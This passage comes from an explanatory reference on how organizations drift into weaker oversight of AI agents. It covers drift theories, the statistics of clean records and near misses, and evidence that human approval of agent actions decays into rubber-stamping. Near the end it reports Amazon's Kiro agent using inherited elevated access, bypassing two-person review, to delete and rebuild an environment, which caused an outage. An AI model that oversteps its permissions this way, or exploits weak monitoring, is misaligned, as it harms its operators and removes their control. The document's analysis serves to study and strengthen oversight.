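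| Snook's practical drift | Each unit's practice, away from the written procedure | Rules that fit the local task badly | People know their own shortcuts but not those of other units | Units that drifted separately must suddenly work together |

Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* contrasts Rasmussen and Dekker more sharply. In its reading, Rasmussen thinks the boundary exists but is poorly marked, while Dekker thinks nobody can know where it is until the crash. Flight 261 does not fit the second view neatly, because mechanics could measure the play in the screw to a thousandth of an inch and had a written limit for it. The airline lost track of the wear because it no longer measured often enough.

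### The refund company under each theory

The company described at the start of this reference had cut its reviewers from six to one and raised the agent's refund limit from $50 to $1,000. Vaughan would probably begin with the accounts department, which has a code for writing off double payments. The staff know about the fault and have an explanation for it, so she would expect them to compare the next bad month with the last one instead of with the first year. The large loss would come when the familiar fault combined with an unfamiliar condition. For example, an update to the payment software might cause the agent to pay a customer fifty times instead of twice.

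Rasmussen would look at the direction of change and expect the limit to keep rising and the reviews to keep shrinking as long as both save money and nobody can see a boundary. He would also expect little from a narrow repair. If the company traced a large loss to one fraudulent message and blocked messages of that kind, he would expect another kind of message or a simple software fault to cause a similar loss eventually.

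Dekker's list includes earlier causes and causes outside the company. The initial condition might be the decision to buy an agent that can send money without confirmation from a second system. The protective body might be an external auditor who approved each new limit after comparing it with the previous one. The company could then suffer a serious loss while complying with every limit in force, and an investigator who looked only for violations would find none.

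Snook's theory makes a different prediction about timing, that failure comes when groups used to working separately suddenly need each other. Suppose the company recalls a faulty heater, and 6,000 customers ask for refunds in two days. The support manager assumes that the finance department will hold back doubtful payments, while the finance manager assumes that reviewers are reading the claims. Both fall back on the launch procedure, which assigns the work to six reviewers, but only one is left. The company pays several hundred fraudulent claims along with the genuine ones. Each manager's arrangement had worked for two years because neither manager had urgently needed the other.

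The theories also differ on what warnings the company could expect. Vaughan would expect a trail of recorded anomalies. If Rasmussen is right, near misses may become more common as the work approaches the boundary, although strong remaining defences can hide them. Under Snook's theory, neither anomalies nor near misses need to increase. Both departments could report steady error rates and satisfied customers until the morning of the recall, because neither measures how they work together under strain.

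### Whether the boundary can be measured

Critics can object that Rasmussen's boundary is only a metaphor. If nobody can say where it lies before an accident, the model can be made to fit any safety record afterward and can never be proved wrong. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) notes that Rasmussen's diagram looks like a state space, a mathematical map on which each point represents a specific state of the system. But the diagram has no axes, so there is no way to place a real organization on it. *Rasmussen and practical drift* concedes that the boundary is fuzzy in practice and moves over time, for instance when an organization introduces new technology.

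Rasmussen accepted part of this objection. He thought engineers could identify the conditions for safe operation in nuclear and chemical plants, where the hazard is well defined and analysts can calculate how the defences might fail together. For less structured work he called the problem "still a research issue". The boundary can therefore be specified in some settings. The permitted play in the MD-83's screw was one part of such a boundary, expressed as a number, but nobody has an equivalent number for the refund company.

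Several researchers have tried to turn the model into a simulation. In *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, Morrison and Wears used system dynamics, a method that represents an organization as quantities that affect one another over time. For example, pressure for output may reduce safety work, and a near miss may restore some of it. Their simulated organization drifted toward the boundary and operated dangerously close to it, as Rasmussen had described. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) applied the same method experimentally to the safety culture of NASA's crewed space program.

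A simulation of this kind can show that Rasmussen's assumptions produce drift, which a diagram cannot. It can also help people compare possible remedies. But Morrison and Wears built the pressures into their model because Rasmussen had described them, so the model's agreement with his description is not evidence that real organizations behave that way. A particular company also can't use the simulated boundary to locate its own.

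Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, took measurements from running software instead. When one program fails to get an answer from another, it can try again. A retry may rescue the request, but it also adds work, and too many retries can overload the system. Krasnovsky counted the initial attempts, *F*, and the repeated attempts, *R*, in successive ten-second windows, and calculated the share of attempts that were retries:

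*r* = *R* / (*F* + *R*)

If administrators set a maximum retry share, ρ, the remaining margin is *m* = ρ − *r*, where *r* is the current share of attempts that are retries. In one case the software made 100 initial attempts and 20 retries, so *r* was 16.67%, and a limit of 50% left a margin of 33.33 percentage points. Two test runs had these same figures, but the retry share had just fallen in one and just risen in the other. A manager who looked only at the latest figure would have thought them equally safe, although only the second was moving toward the limit.

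The formula also separates a change in the work from a change in the standard. The margin changes by the change in the limit minus the change in the retry share:

Δ*m* = Δρ − Δ*r*

When Krasnovsky lowered the limit from 50% to 20%, the margin shrank to 3.33 percentage points, although the software's behavior had not changed. The reverse case matters more for drift, because an organization that raises its limit whenever its error rate rises can keep the same margin for years. Reporting the limit and the error rate separately would show that the limit had changed.

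Krasnovsky tested the method on eight recorded runs in which software components split, merged or changed. It gave a result for 304 of 362 assessments and was right each time, whereas a version that ignored the software changes made 48 wrong decisions about whether a limit had been respected. A simpler calculation that tracked those changes did equally well, so the more elaborate mathematics did not explain the success. The faults were artificial, and Krasnovsky states that the link between the limits and actual service failures has not been established. The method also does not measure the organizational pressures that drive Rasmussen's model. It usefully measures movement relative to a limit set by an administrator, but it does not find the point at which the system fails.

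A safety case can supply such a line for an AI system. It is a written argument, made before deployment, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft system that uses automated perception on a runway. To move more aircraft through in good weather, operators might allow larger deviations from the intended path or wait longer before switching the perception function off. The aircraft would then enter states that the original safety case had ruled out. If nothing went wrong, the operators would stop seeing those states as violations, and further relaxations would hide the growing risk. Comparing current operation with the original claims would at least show how far practice had moved.

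Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic than the critics of the metaphor. He adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that migration toward higher risk is predictable, so designers can prevent it or operators can detect it. The direction of migration is easier to predict than the location of the boundary, and the prediction can be tested without knowing that location. If organizations under strong pressure to save money tightened their safeguards as often as they loosened them, that would be strong evidence against Rasmussen's account.

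The refund company could measure how far it has moved with figures it already has. At launch, no money left the account without a reviewer's approval. After five months, the agent handled 400 requests a day with a limit of $50 each, so it could pay out as much as $20,000 a day before anyone looked. By the end of the third year, it handled 800 requests a day with a limit of $1,000 each and could pay out $800,000. No manager had approved this fortyfold increase in exposure as a whole. Whether $800,000 a day is close to the boundary depends on how much the company can afford to lose and how soon somebody would notice, and neither department has worked that out.

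## When a clean record justifies fewer checks

After five months, the support manager at the refund company had a reasonable case for reviewing fewer payments. The agent had handled more than 40,000 requests, its errors had cost little, and nobody had seen a serious fraud. Barkett and colleagues call it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. They are right that such a record doesn't prove a system is safe, since a dangerous one can run for a long time without an accident, but the record can still be useful evidence. If past performance counted for nothing, no organization could justify dropping a check.

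A clean record justifies fewer checks only if four conditions hold: someone would have noticed any failures, future requests will resemble past ones, the system (including its model, instructions and permissions) has not changed, and the record is long enough given the harm a single failure could do. More clean runs help only with the last condition.

### How much a number of clean runs shows

The length of the record is the easiest premise to calculate. Suppose that each use of a system has the same unknown chance *p* of a serious failure, and that one use does not affect another. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* uses in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The question is how large *p* could be before such a clean record would be a surprise. If a surprise means something that happens 5% of the time, the limit is the value of *p* that satisfies

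(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, *n* independent uses with no failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one in twenty records of that length would be clean.

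After 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 3 failures per 10,000 runs. At that rate, a company whose agent runs a million times a year could have 300 serious failures next year, and it would not have needed especially good luck to get 10,000 clean runs.

The Canadian statistician James Hanley published the rule in 1983, in a medical paper on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when keyhole surgery was booming and some surgeons were claiming operations with no deaths or even no complications. The approximation works for more than about 30 cases. For shorter records, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The space shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger launch without losing a crew, which gives a limit of nearly 12%, or one lost shuttle in every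 eight or nine flights. Even a NASA manager who knew nothing about the seals could not have concluded from the flight record alone that the shuttle was safe.

The same calculation applies to periods of time. If use is steady, a clean year rules out only failures that happen more than three times a year on average. The refund company's five months without a serious fraud were compatible with an average of one about every seven weeks.

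The limit is a pessimistic figure rather than a best guess, so comparing it with an observed error rate can mislead. Suppose human clerks made 20 wrong payments in 10,000, and a new agent has made none in 1,000. This record slightly favours the agent, because clerks with that error rate would get through 1,000 payments without a mistake only about 14% of the time. But a manager who compared the agent's limit of 3 in 1,000 with the clerks' observed rate of 2 in 1,000 would conclude that the agent is worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods in this way can produce incoherent assessments, and that combining several probabilities compounds the pessimism.

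### Whether anyone would have seen the failures

The rule of three assumes that people know about every failure. Suppose instead that the checks catch a share *d* of them. The chance that a run produces a failure somebody notices is then *pd*, and a record with no noticed failures limits only that product. Dividing by *d* gives the limit on the true rate:

*p* < 3/(*nd*)

The share *d* is the fraction of cases that reviewers examine multiplied by the fraction of errors they recognize in those cases. A reviewer who reads one case in ten and recognizes 80% of the errors catches 8% overall. Ten thousand apparently clean runs then provide only as much evidence as 800 runs in which every error would have been caught, and the limit rises from one failure in 3,333 runs to one in 267.

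The next table is for an agent that runs 10,000 times with a true failure rate of one in 1,000, so about ten failures occur whatever the reviewers do.

| Share of failures the checks catch | Failures reviewers see, on average | Chance that they see none | Limit on the true rate if they see none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.01% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.7% | 1 in 1,667 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 37% | 1 in 333 |
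| 0.05 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 in 167 |

Cutting the checks from the first level to the third lowers the reported failures from nine to one, much as the refund company's count of errors fell. At the third level, the chance of a period with no reported failures is better than one in three. A manager may reasonably take this as an improvement and cut the checks again, which would reduce the reported failures further. This is the central feedback loop in organizational drift. Most bad management decisions eventually lead to worse figures, but a decision to check less leads to better ones, at least until a failure is large enough for someone to notice without checking.

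When reviewers check fewer cases, they find fewer errors, so a system can look more reliable even if its error rate hasn't changed. If reviewers choose cases at random, the manager can correct for the smaller number of reviews by dividing the errors found by the number of cases reviewed instead of by all the runs. One error in 1,000 reviewed cases is the same rate as nine in 9,000. This does not help if the reviewers read only complaints, or if they have begun to miss errors in the cases they read, as people tend to do when a system usually works.

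Some failures are obvious without a review. Everybody hears about an airliner crash, so an airline's record of no crashes is accurate however little it inspects. But a leaked file may surface a year later or not at all. Even when a disaster would be obvious, its early signs may not be. NASA learned about its burned O-rings because inspectors took the recovered boosters apart.

### Near misses that pass for successes

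People may also notice a near miss but count it as a success. When the bank blocked the 300 fraudulent refunds, the company lost nothing, so a manager who recorded only losses would have entered another clean day. Counting the batch as one failure by the agent, instead of none, would have raised the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The record would then have supported less confidence than before.

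Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested how people judge near misses, in which luck prevents a failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager whose mission failed.

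A second set of studies looked at what people then do. In one experiment, participants used estimates of possible wheel damage to plan a vehicle's daily operations, and the students among them could earn payoffs. According to the supplement by Dillon and Tinsley, everyone received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

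The participants felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Lowering it could have been sensible, because surviving a danger several times is some evidence that the danger is smaller than it seemed, but Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that this does not explain the result. A manager could likewise leave the probability in an organization's risk register unchanged and still accept a risk that they would have rejected at the same probability a year earlier.

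Expertise does not seem to protect people from the effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes later studies by the same two researchers and Matthew Cronin, whose participants included members of the public and professionals in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had narrowly escaped flood damage chose less insurance than others did, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

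However, the precautions people take after a near miss depend heavily on how it is described. Dillon's *Close encounters* separates near misses that people take as a sign of resilience from those they take as a sign of vulnerability. "The storm missed us" tends to reduce precautions, and people tend to take more of them if the story is instead "the storm almost destroyed the house." In an experiment in Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer protective measures against a hurricane than people who read about a near miss with obvious damage or read nothing about earlier storms. Reading about the harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, which explained part of the difference, but it did not change their appetite for risk.

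Most of this evidence comes from individuals responding to short hypothetical cases, whereas a company decides through meetings, budgets and procedures. Real organizations sometimes do better. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports Madsen's finding that NASA was better at recognizing near misses when its leaders backed up their talk about safety and emphasized a project's significance. In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, risk analysts conclude that large American airlines learn from close calls but may still take some as proof that their safety systems work.

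*People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025) tested this tendency in a much larger set of experiments, where only luck could explain past success. More than 12,000 people predicted the results of five fair coin tosses, then estimated how many of another 20 they would predict correctly. The best estimate was always ten. Depending on the experiment, each additional lucky guess raised the average estimate by 0.67 to 1.2. Luckier participants also placed riskier bets on later tosses. People who knew more about probability were more modest about their ability, but past luck influenced them about as much as it influenced everyone else.

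Good luck made participants somewhat overconfident, with an average estimate often only slightly above ten, but bad luck made them pessimistic by a wider margin. If organizations respond the same way, an early accident could lead to more checking than the evidence justifies. Drift theories mostly leave out that possibility, because researchers usually start with a disaster and work backwards.

### What a check is worth

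How long a record has to be depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a check costs *c* for each run and averts a loss *L* whenever the agent fails. It saves *pL* per run on average, so it pays for itself as long as the failure rate is above *c*/*L*. A clean and fully checked record puts the failure rate below 3/*n*. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the check costs more than it saves once 3/*n* is smaller than *c*/*L*, which means

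*n* > 3*L*/*c*

If a failure costs $50,000 and a check costs $2, the check is worth keeping until the company has about 75,000 clean, fully checked runs. At 400 runs a day, five days a week, that takes about nine months. The company will by then have spent $150,000 on checks, three times the cost of one failure. This ratio is the same for any prices, because the number of runs needed is 3*L*/*c*, where *L* is the cost of a failure and *c* is the cost of a check.

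Small refund errors are an easier case because they were common enough for the company to measure. The agent got one decision in 200 wrong. If no payment can exceed $50, wrong decisions cost an average of at most 25 cents per request. If a review costs $2, the support manager was right that reviewing every payment cost more than it saved. At a limit of $400, the average loss could reach $2 per request, and at $1,000 it could reach $5. Reviewing every payment might then have been worth the cost again, depending on the size of a typical wrong payment, but the company never repeated the calculation as the limit rose.

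Bayesian statisticians object to using the 95% limit in a calculation like this. They start with a probability distribution for the failure rate, called a prior, and update it as results come in. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately cautious figure can lead to worse decisions later, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A company that treats every clean process as if it failed at the highest plausible rate may keep reviewers on refunds when they would prevent more harm elsewhere.

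With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the expected rate after *n* clean runs is about 1/*n*, and the check stops paying for itself after 25,000 runs instead of 75,000. Another standard "neutral" prior, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 12,500. The paper notes that neutral priors can conflict in this way and recommends using real prior information instead. For example, if other companies with the same agent have had $50,000 failures, the refund company should demand a longer record than a neutral prior suggests. The 75,000 figure is best treated as a cautious default for a company that has only its own results to go on.

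The formula can also mislead a company whose checks are poor. If reviewers recognize only one failure in ten, 75,000 runs without a catch still suggest that their work saves less than it costs. But the reviewers may be missing failures, in which case the company needs a better check. The company would need 750,000 runs without a catch, ten times as many, to conclude that the agent is safe enough to run unchecked.

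For very large losses, no realistic record is long enough. If a failure could cost $50 million and a check still costs $2, the company would need 75 million clean runs. At 400 runs each working day, this would take more than 700 years. If nobody can put an upper limit on the loss, no number of clean runs is enough. The company would then have to rely on other evidence, such as tests under deliberately difficult conditions, or limit the damage directly. A daily limit of $1,000 in refunds per card would have taken effect immediately and reduced the possible loss on the 300 fraudulent refunds from $117,000 to $1,000.

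### How updates, permissions and shared errors weaken a record

All these calculations require independent events and a constant probability. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, states both conditions for the rule of three. They are fairly realistic for a machine that stamps out the same part all day, but less so for an AI agent.

Removing a check changes the system that produced the clean record. Suppose an agent tries to make ten disastrous payments in 10,000 runs and reviewers stop all ten. The company has suffered no losses, but that result doesn't show what the agent would do without reviewers. To judge the agent alone, the company has to count the ten attempts as failures. If it counts only actual losses, it could mistake the reviewers' success for evidence that they are unnecessary.

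A model update raises a similar problem. If the supplier replaces the model every month and the agent handles 10,000 requests in that time, no single version can reach 75,000 clean runs, however long the service has been running. Discarding the old record completely would be too strict if the versions behave alike, but the company would have to show that they do. It can test this by running both on the same old cases. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers treat earlier deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and gather new safety evidence for each more capable generation.

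New permissions change the size of a possible loss and the kind of work. When the finance manager raised the limit from $50 to $150, the agent had never decided a $120 claim, so *n* was zero for claims of that size and the rule of three gave no upper bound. The old cases were still somewhat relevant, since a photograph of a broken plate is much like a photograph of a broken lamp. They were less relevant to fraud, because a higher limit attracts people who would not have bothered to cheat the company out of $50.

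The same difficulty can arise within an unchanged workload. If 50 of the 10,000 clean requests were in Portuguese, the record for Portuguese is 50 clean runs, and the limit is 6%. If the company expanded into Brazil, Portuguese requests could become half of its business. The total number of runs would then greatly overstate how much the company knew about the work ahead.

Errors can also be correlated, so that one makes others more likely. Ten thousand requests might come from only 100 standard forms, and the agent might handle all requests on the same form alike. The company then has closer to 100 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. Correlation also makes the losses larger, because a message that fools the agent once will probably fool it 300 times before anyone reacts.

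A second AI model that checks the first can have the same weakness. Layered defences multiply their protection only when they fail independently, and a second model that misses exactly the same errors as the first adds nothing. The company could fail to notice this, because the two models would almost always agree and their shared mistakes would appear in its records as correct decisions.

### The case for checking less

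Factories have long used formal rules to reduce inspection after good results. In the American military standard MIL-STD-105 and its international counterpart, ISO 2859-1, an inspector tests a random sample from each delivery, or *lot*, and accepts or rejects the whole lot. Under MIL-STD-105, if ten lots in a row pass, production is steady and the responsible authority agrees, the inspector may move to reduced inspection, which cuts the usual sample for a lot of 2,000 items from 125 to 50. After one rejected lot, the inspector returns to normal inspection. If two of five consecutive lots fail, the inspector applies a stricter test until five in a row have passed.

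These standards support the premise that a long enough record can justify less checking, and they also help keep the other premises true. Inspectors keep taking samples, so defects remain visible, and irregular production ends the reduced inspection even if no lot has failed. The support manager took a similar step by going from reviewing every payment to reviewing one in ten, but the company had no rule for returning to full review.

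The comparison works best for common and fairly harmless errors. If an agent gets one decision in 200 wrong, a random sample of 125 contains no errors about 53% of the time, and a sample of 50 contains none about 78% of the time. A buyer of screws can accept that, because a few bad screws in a box cost little. Samples of this size provide almost no information about a failure that happens once in 50,000 runs and costs $100,000.

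Hollnagel's defence of everyday variation leads to a different argument. He uses *Safety-I* for the traditional view, in which safety means that few things go wrong and researchers study accidents. In *Safety-II*, safety means the ability to succeed under changing conditions, and researchers study ordinary work that goes well. For example, a refund reviewer might notice that a customer has photographed the wrong item and phone her, although no procedure mentions this.

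Safety-II supports the premise that future work will go as well as past work, even when the requests change, because people adapt to what they find. It gives much less support to cutting the number of reviewers. If reviewers have been quietly solving problems that the procedure does not cover, they are partly responsible for the good record, and a company that goes from six reviewers to one loses most of its ability to solve those problems. A manager who took Safety-II seriously would watch the reviewers work before deciding how many to keep.

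The most distinctive argument for relaxing checks on AI is that the models may improve. Safe flights did not make NASA's O-rings seal any better, but a supplier can correct an agent's known errors and release a version that makes fewer of them. The old record then overstates the present danger, so a change to the system can be a reason to relax checks as well as to keep them. In that case, keeping every check from the first month would waste money and delay refunds.

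The improvement has to show up in a measurement that doesn't depend on how closely reviewers look. The refund company could run the old and new versions on the same past requests and have people grade the decisions with equal care, without knowing which version made each one. It would also need enough requests to tell a real improvement from chance. If the new version halves the error rate from one in 200 to one in 400, a test on 2,000 requests would find about ten errors from the old version and five from the new one, which could easily happen even if the two were equally accurate.

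## How people stop checking a system that usually works

The formula *p* < 3/(*nd*) treats *d*, the share of failures that the checks catch, as fixed, but this share tends to fall as people get used to a reliable system. Reviewers pay less attention or approve by habit, an agent keeps permissions that nobody reconsiders, and staff lose the skill to recognize mistakes. All of this can happen without any change to the written procedure.

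### Attention

*Automation complacency* means that people monitor an automated system less once they have found it reliable. Psychologists studied lapses of attention well before they studied automation. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on AI coding tools, describes Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people watched a clock-like dial for rare signals. Their accuracy dropped steeply within the first half-hour and stayed low.

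*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) showed that people miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant. Volunteers without pilot training steered and managed the fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch any fault the automation missed. For one group the automation was equally reliable throughout, and for another it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. The group with constant reliability caught about 33% of the missed faults, and the group with varying reliability caught about 82%.

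In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults. The volunteers in the first experiment could therefore probably see the faults well enough, but their attention was on the other two tasks. Up to a point this is sensible, since a person with three jobs should look less often at the one that seldom goes wrong. But a reliable system rarely gives people a reason to look more often, so they can't easily tell when they are checking too little. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the resulting gap between actual and justified reliance "calibration debt". They offer the term as a way of thinking about the problem and present no new measurements.

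An automated aid can leave people worse off than no aid. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, compared with 3% for people working without it.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-ray scans of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything give up each search sooner.

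This effect offsets part of the benefit of a better system. In 1,000 pictures, the volunteers would miss 16 tools if there were 100 and three if there were ten, so a tenfold fall in targets reduces misses only about fivefold. The refund agent's errors, at one decision in 200, are rarer than any of the targets in the experiment. If the six reviewers had missed 30% of them, three wrong payments a week would have gone out even at launch, when a person approved every payment.

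These experiments lasted hours, and the volunteers had little at stake. The results explain how one person's attention weakens during a session, but not why an organization lets its reviews lapse over several years.

### Approval by habit

Software developers now face this problem many times a day. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes programs and runs commands on the developer's computer, and for a long time it asked permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the longer plans the agent proposes, but this may often be because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates are hard to compare.

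Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

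The testers were not protecting their own work, and people might be more careful with their own files. The decline within a session may also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw one planted command, so the early and late figures describe different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Even so, the early rate of 17% is very low for a check meant to stop dangerous commands.

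Anthropic tested auto mode, an automated classifier that judges each action in place of the user, on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Adding a human reviewer behind the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so using both would have given much less protection than their separate rates suggest.

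In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its main subscription plans. The company planned this relaxation of human approval, published test results, and set a rule for returning to human approval. If the agent can't make progress after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. That rule is weak because it relies on the same human approval that performed so badly in the experiment. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption.

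Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign people to a mode, and the flagged sessions were not a random sample, so part of the difference may come from who chose each mode and for what work.

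A slower change appears in reviews of finished code. On public software projects, a contributor submits a proposed change as a *pull request*, and a reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for corrections. Yu, Jia and colleagues (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents during about seven months of 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

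In the same projects, approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8% to 29.1% by June, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient with everyone. The median size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, so easier reviews do not obviously explain the rise. However, 28% of the reviewers became less approving, and the average shift was small by the usual statistical measure.

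Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, even if reviewers read it as carefully as before, because a comment often records a problem the reviewer has found. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly and cannot rule out that it improved.

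The median wait between a pull request and its review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to growing queues rather than slower reading. If they are right, workload may explain part of the change, because a reviewer with forty requests waiting has a reason to approve quickly, whatever she thinks of the agent.

A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), tested whether reviewers' comments became perfunctory before their approval rates rose, which would have given managers an early warning. Simple word counts did not show this pattern. Reviewers comment on widely different things, such as naming, tests and documentation, and the shift in approvals may be too small to affect the counts noticeably.

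### Less approval, more interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code approve individual actions less often but interrupt the agent more often while it is working. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between the user's messages.

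Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve every step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong. On this view, supervision improves because a person who no longer reads dozens of harmless requests can watch the result. The company adds that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, which people can do without approving every action.

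The rise in interruptions does not show that people are watching more closely, however, because it could come entirely from greater use of automatic approval. Suppose that users never interrupt when they approve each step, and that sessions of both kinds contain equally many turns. A new user who interrupts 5% of all turns and lets the agent run freely in 20% of sessions then interrupts 25% of the turns in those sessions. For an experienced user, the corresponding figures are 9%, 40% and 22.5%. The assumption that users never interrupt when approving each step is extreme, but under it experienced users interrupt free-running turns slightly less often than new users do.

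Users' reasons for interrupting are also mostly unrelated to safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because they found the agent slow or stuck (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories do not separate them. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic notes that approving each step is less practical in a long task, but as a result people are less involved where mistakes are harder to foresee.

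The study's findings could therefore reflect either better supervision or ordinary drift. The people with 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the beginning. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to plant dangerous actions in sessions that run without approval and count how many users stop them in time. For a company, it also matters whether somebody chose the new method and compared it with the old one. A team that drops approval still has a check if it agrees who will watch the agent's work, but it has probably lost that check if its members just turn off the requests one by one because they are annoying.

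### Permissions that outlive their purpose

The refund company's agent could become more dangerous without any change to its payment limit. Suppose that during a postal strike an engineer allows it to change delivery addresses, so that parcels don't pile up at a closed depot. The permission stays in place after the strike ends. A year later a different engineer allows the agent to send replacements for broken goods. Someone who has broken into a customer's account can now report a faulty coffee machine and have the agent send the replacement to a new address. Each permission was reasonable when it was granted, but neither engineer considered the combination.

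Permissions spread because the people who grant them see the benefit at once. A refused action stops their work, and a broader permission lets it continue. Withdrawing an old permission saves no time and may break something, so people tend to put it off.

As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let certain commands run without asking for approval. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43% had rules such as permission to run any Python program, which is nearly the same thing because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had either switched off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands of this kind.

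Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, treat lingering authority as a distinct kind of failure. They began with 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. To find cases that involved agents, they searched for 98 named products, a tag that marks agentic systems, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. These searches produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They read the news reports behind each record and dropped 255 because no agent was involved, no harm had occurred, or the harm had not arisen between the agent and the people dealing with it. They derived twelve failure types from the remaining 695 incidents, and one incident can belong to several types.

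They assign 44 incidents to the "overextension of delegated authority", in which a permission granted for one purpose extends to other activities. A separate type, with 261 incidents, covers agents that exceed their current task. An assistant that buys eggs when the user only asked for prices has exceeded its task. If it still has the user's card details a year later and uses them for an unrelated purchase, it has overextended an old permission. The two types need different safeguards, because clearer instructions might prevent the egg purchase but would not cancel a forgotten permission.

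One of the 44 incidents involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025 an engineer assigned it to fix a bug, and it inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the normal requirement that two people approve changes to working systems. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened the review requirements afterwards. In another case, more than 20,000 GitHub repositories remained partly readable through Microsoft's Copilot after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because the assistant kept copies from when they were public.

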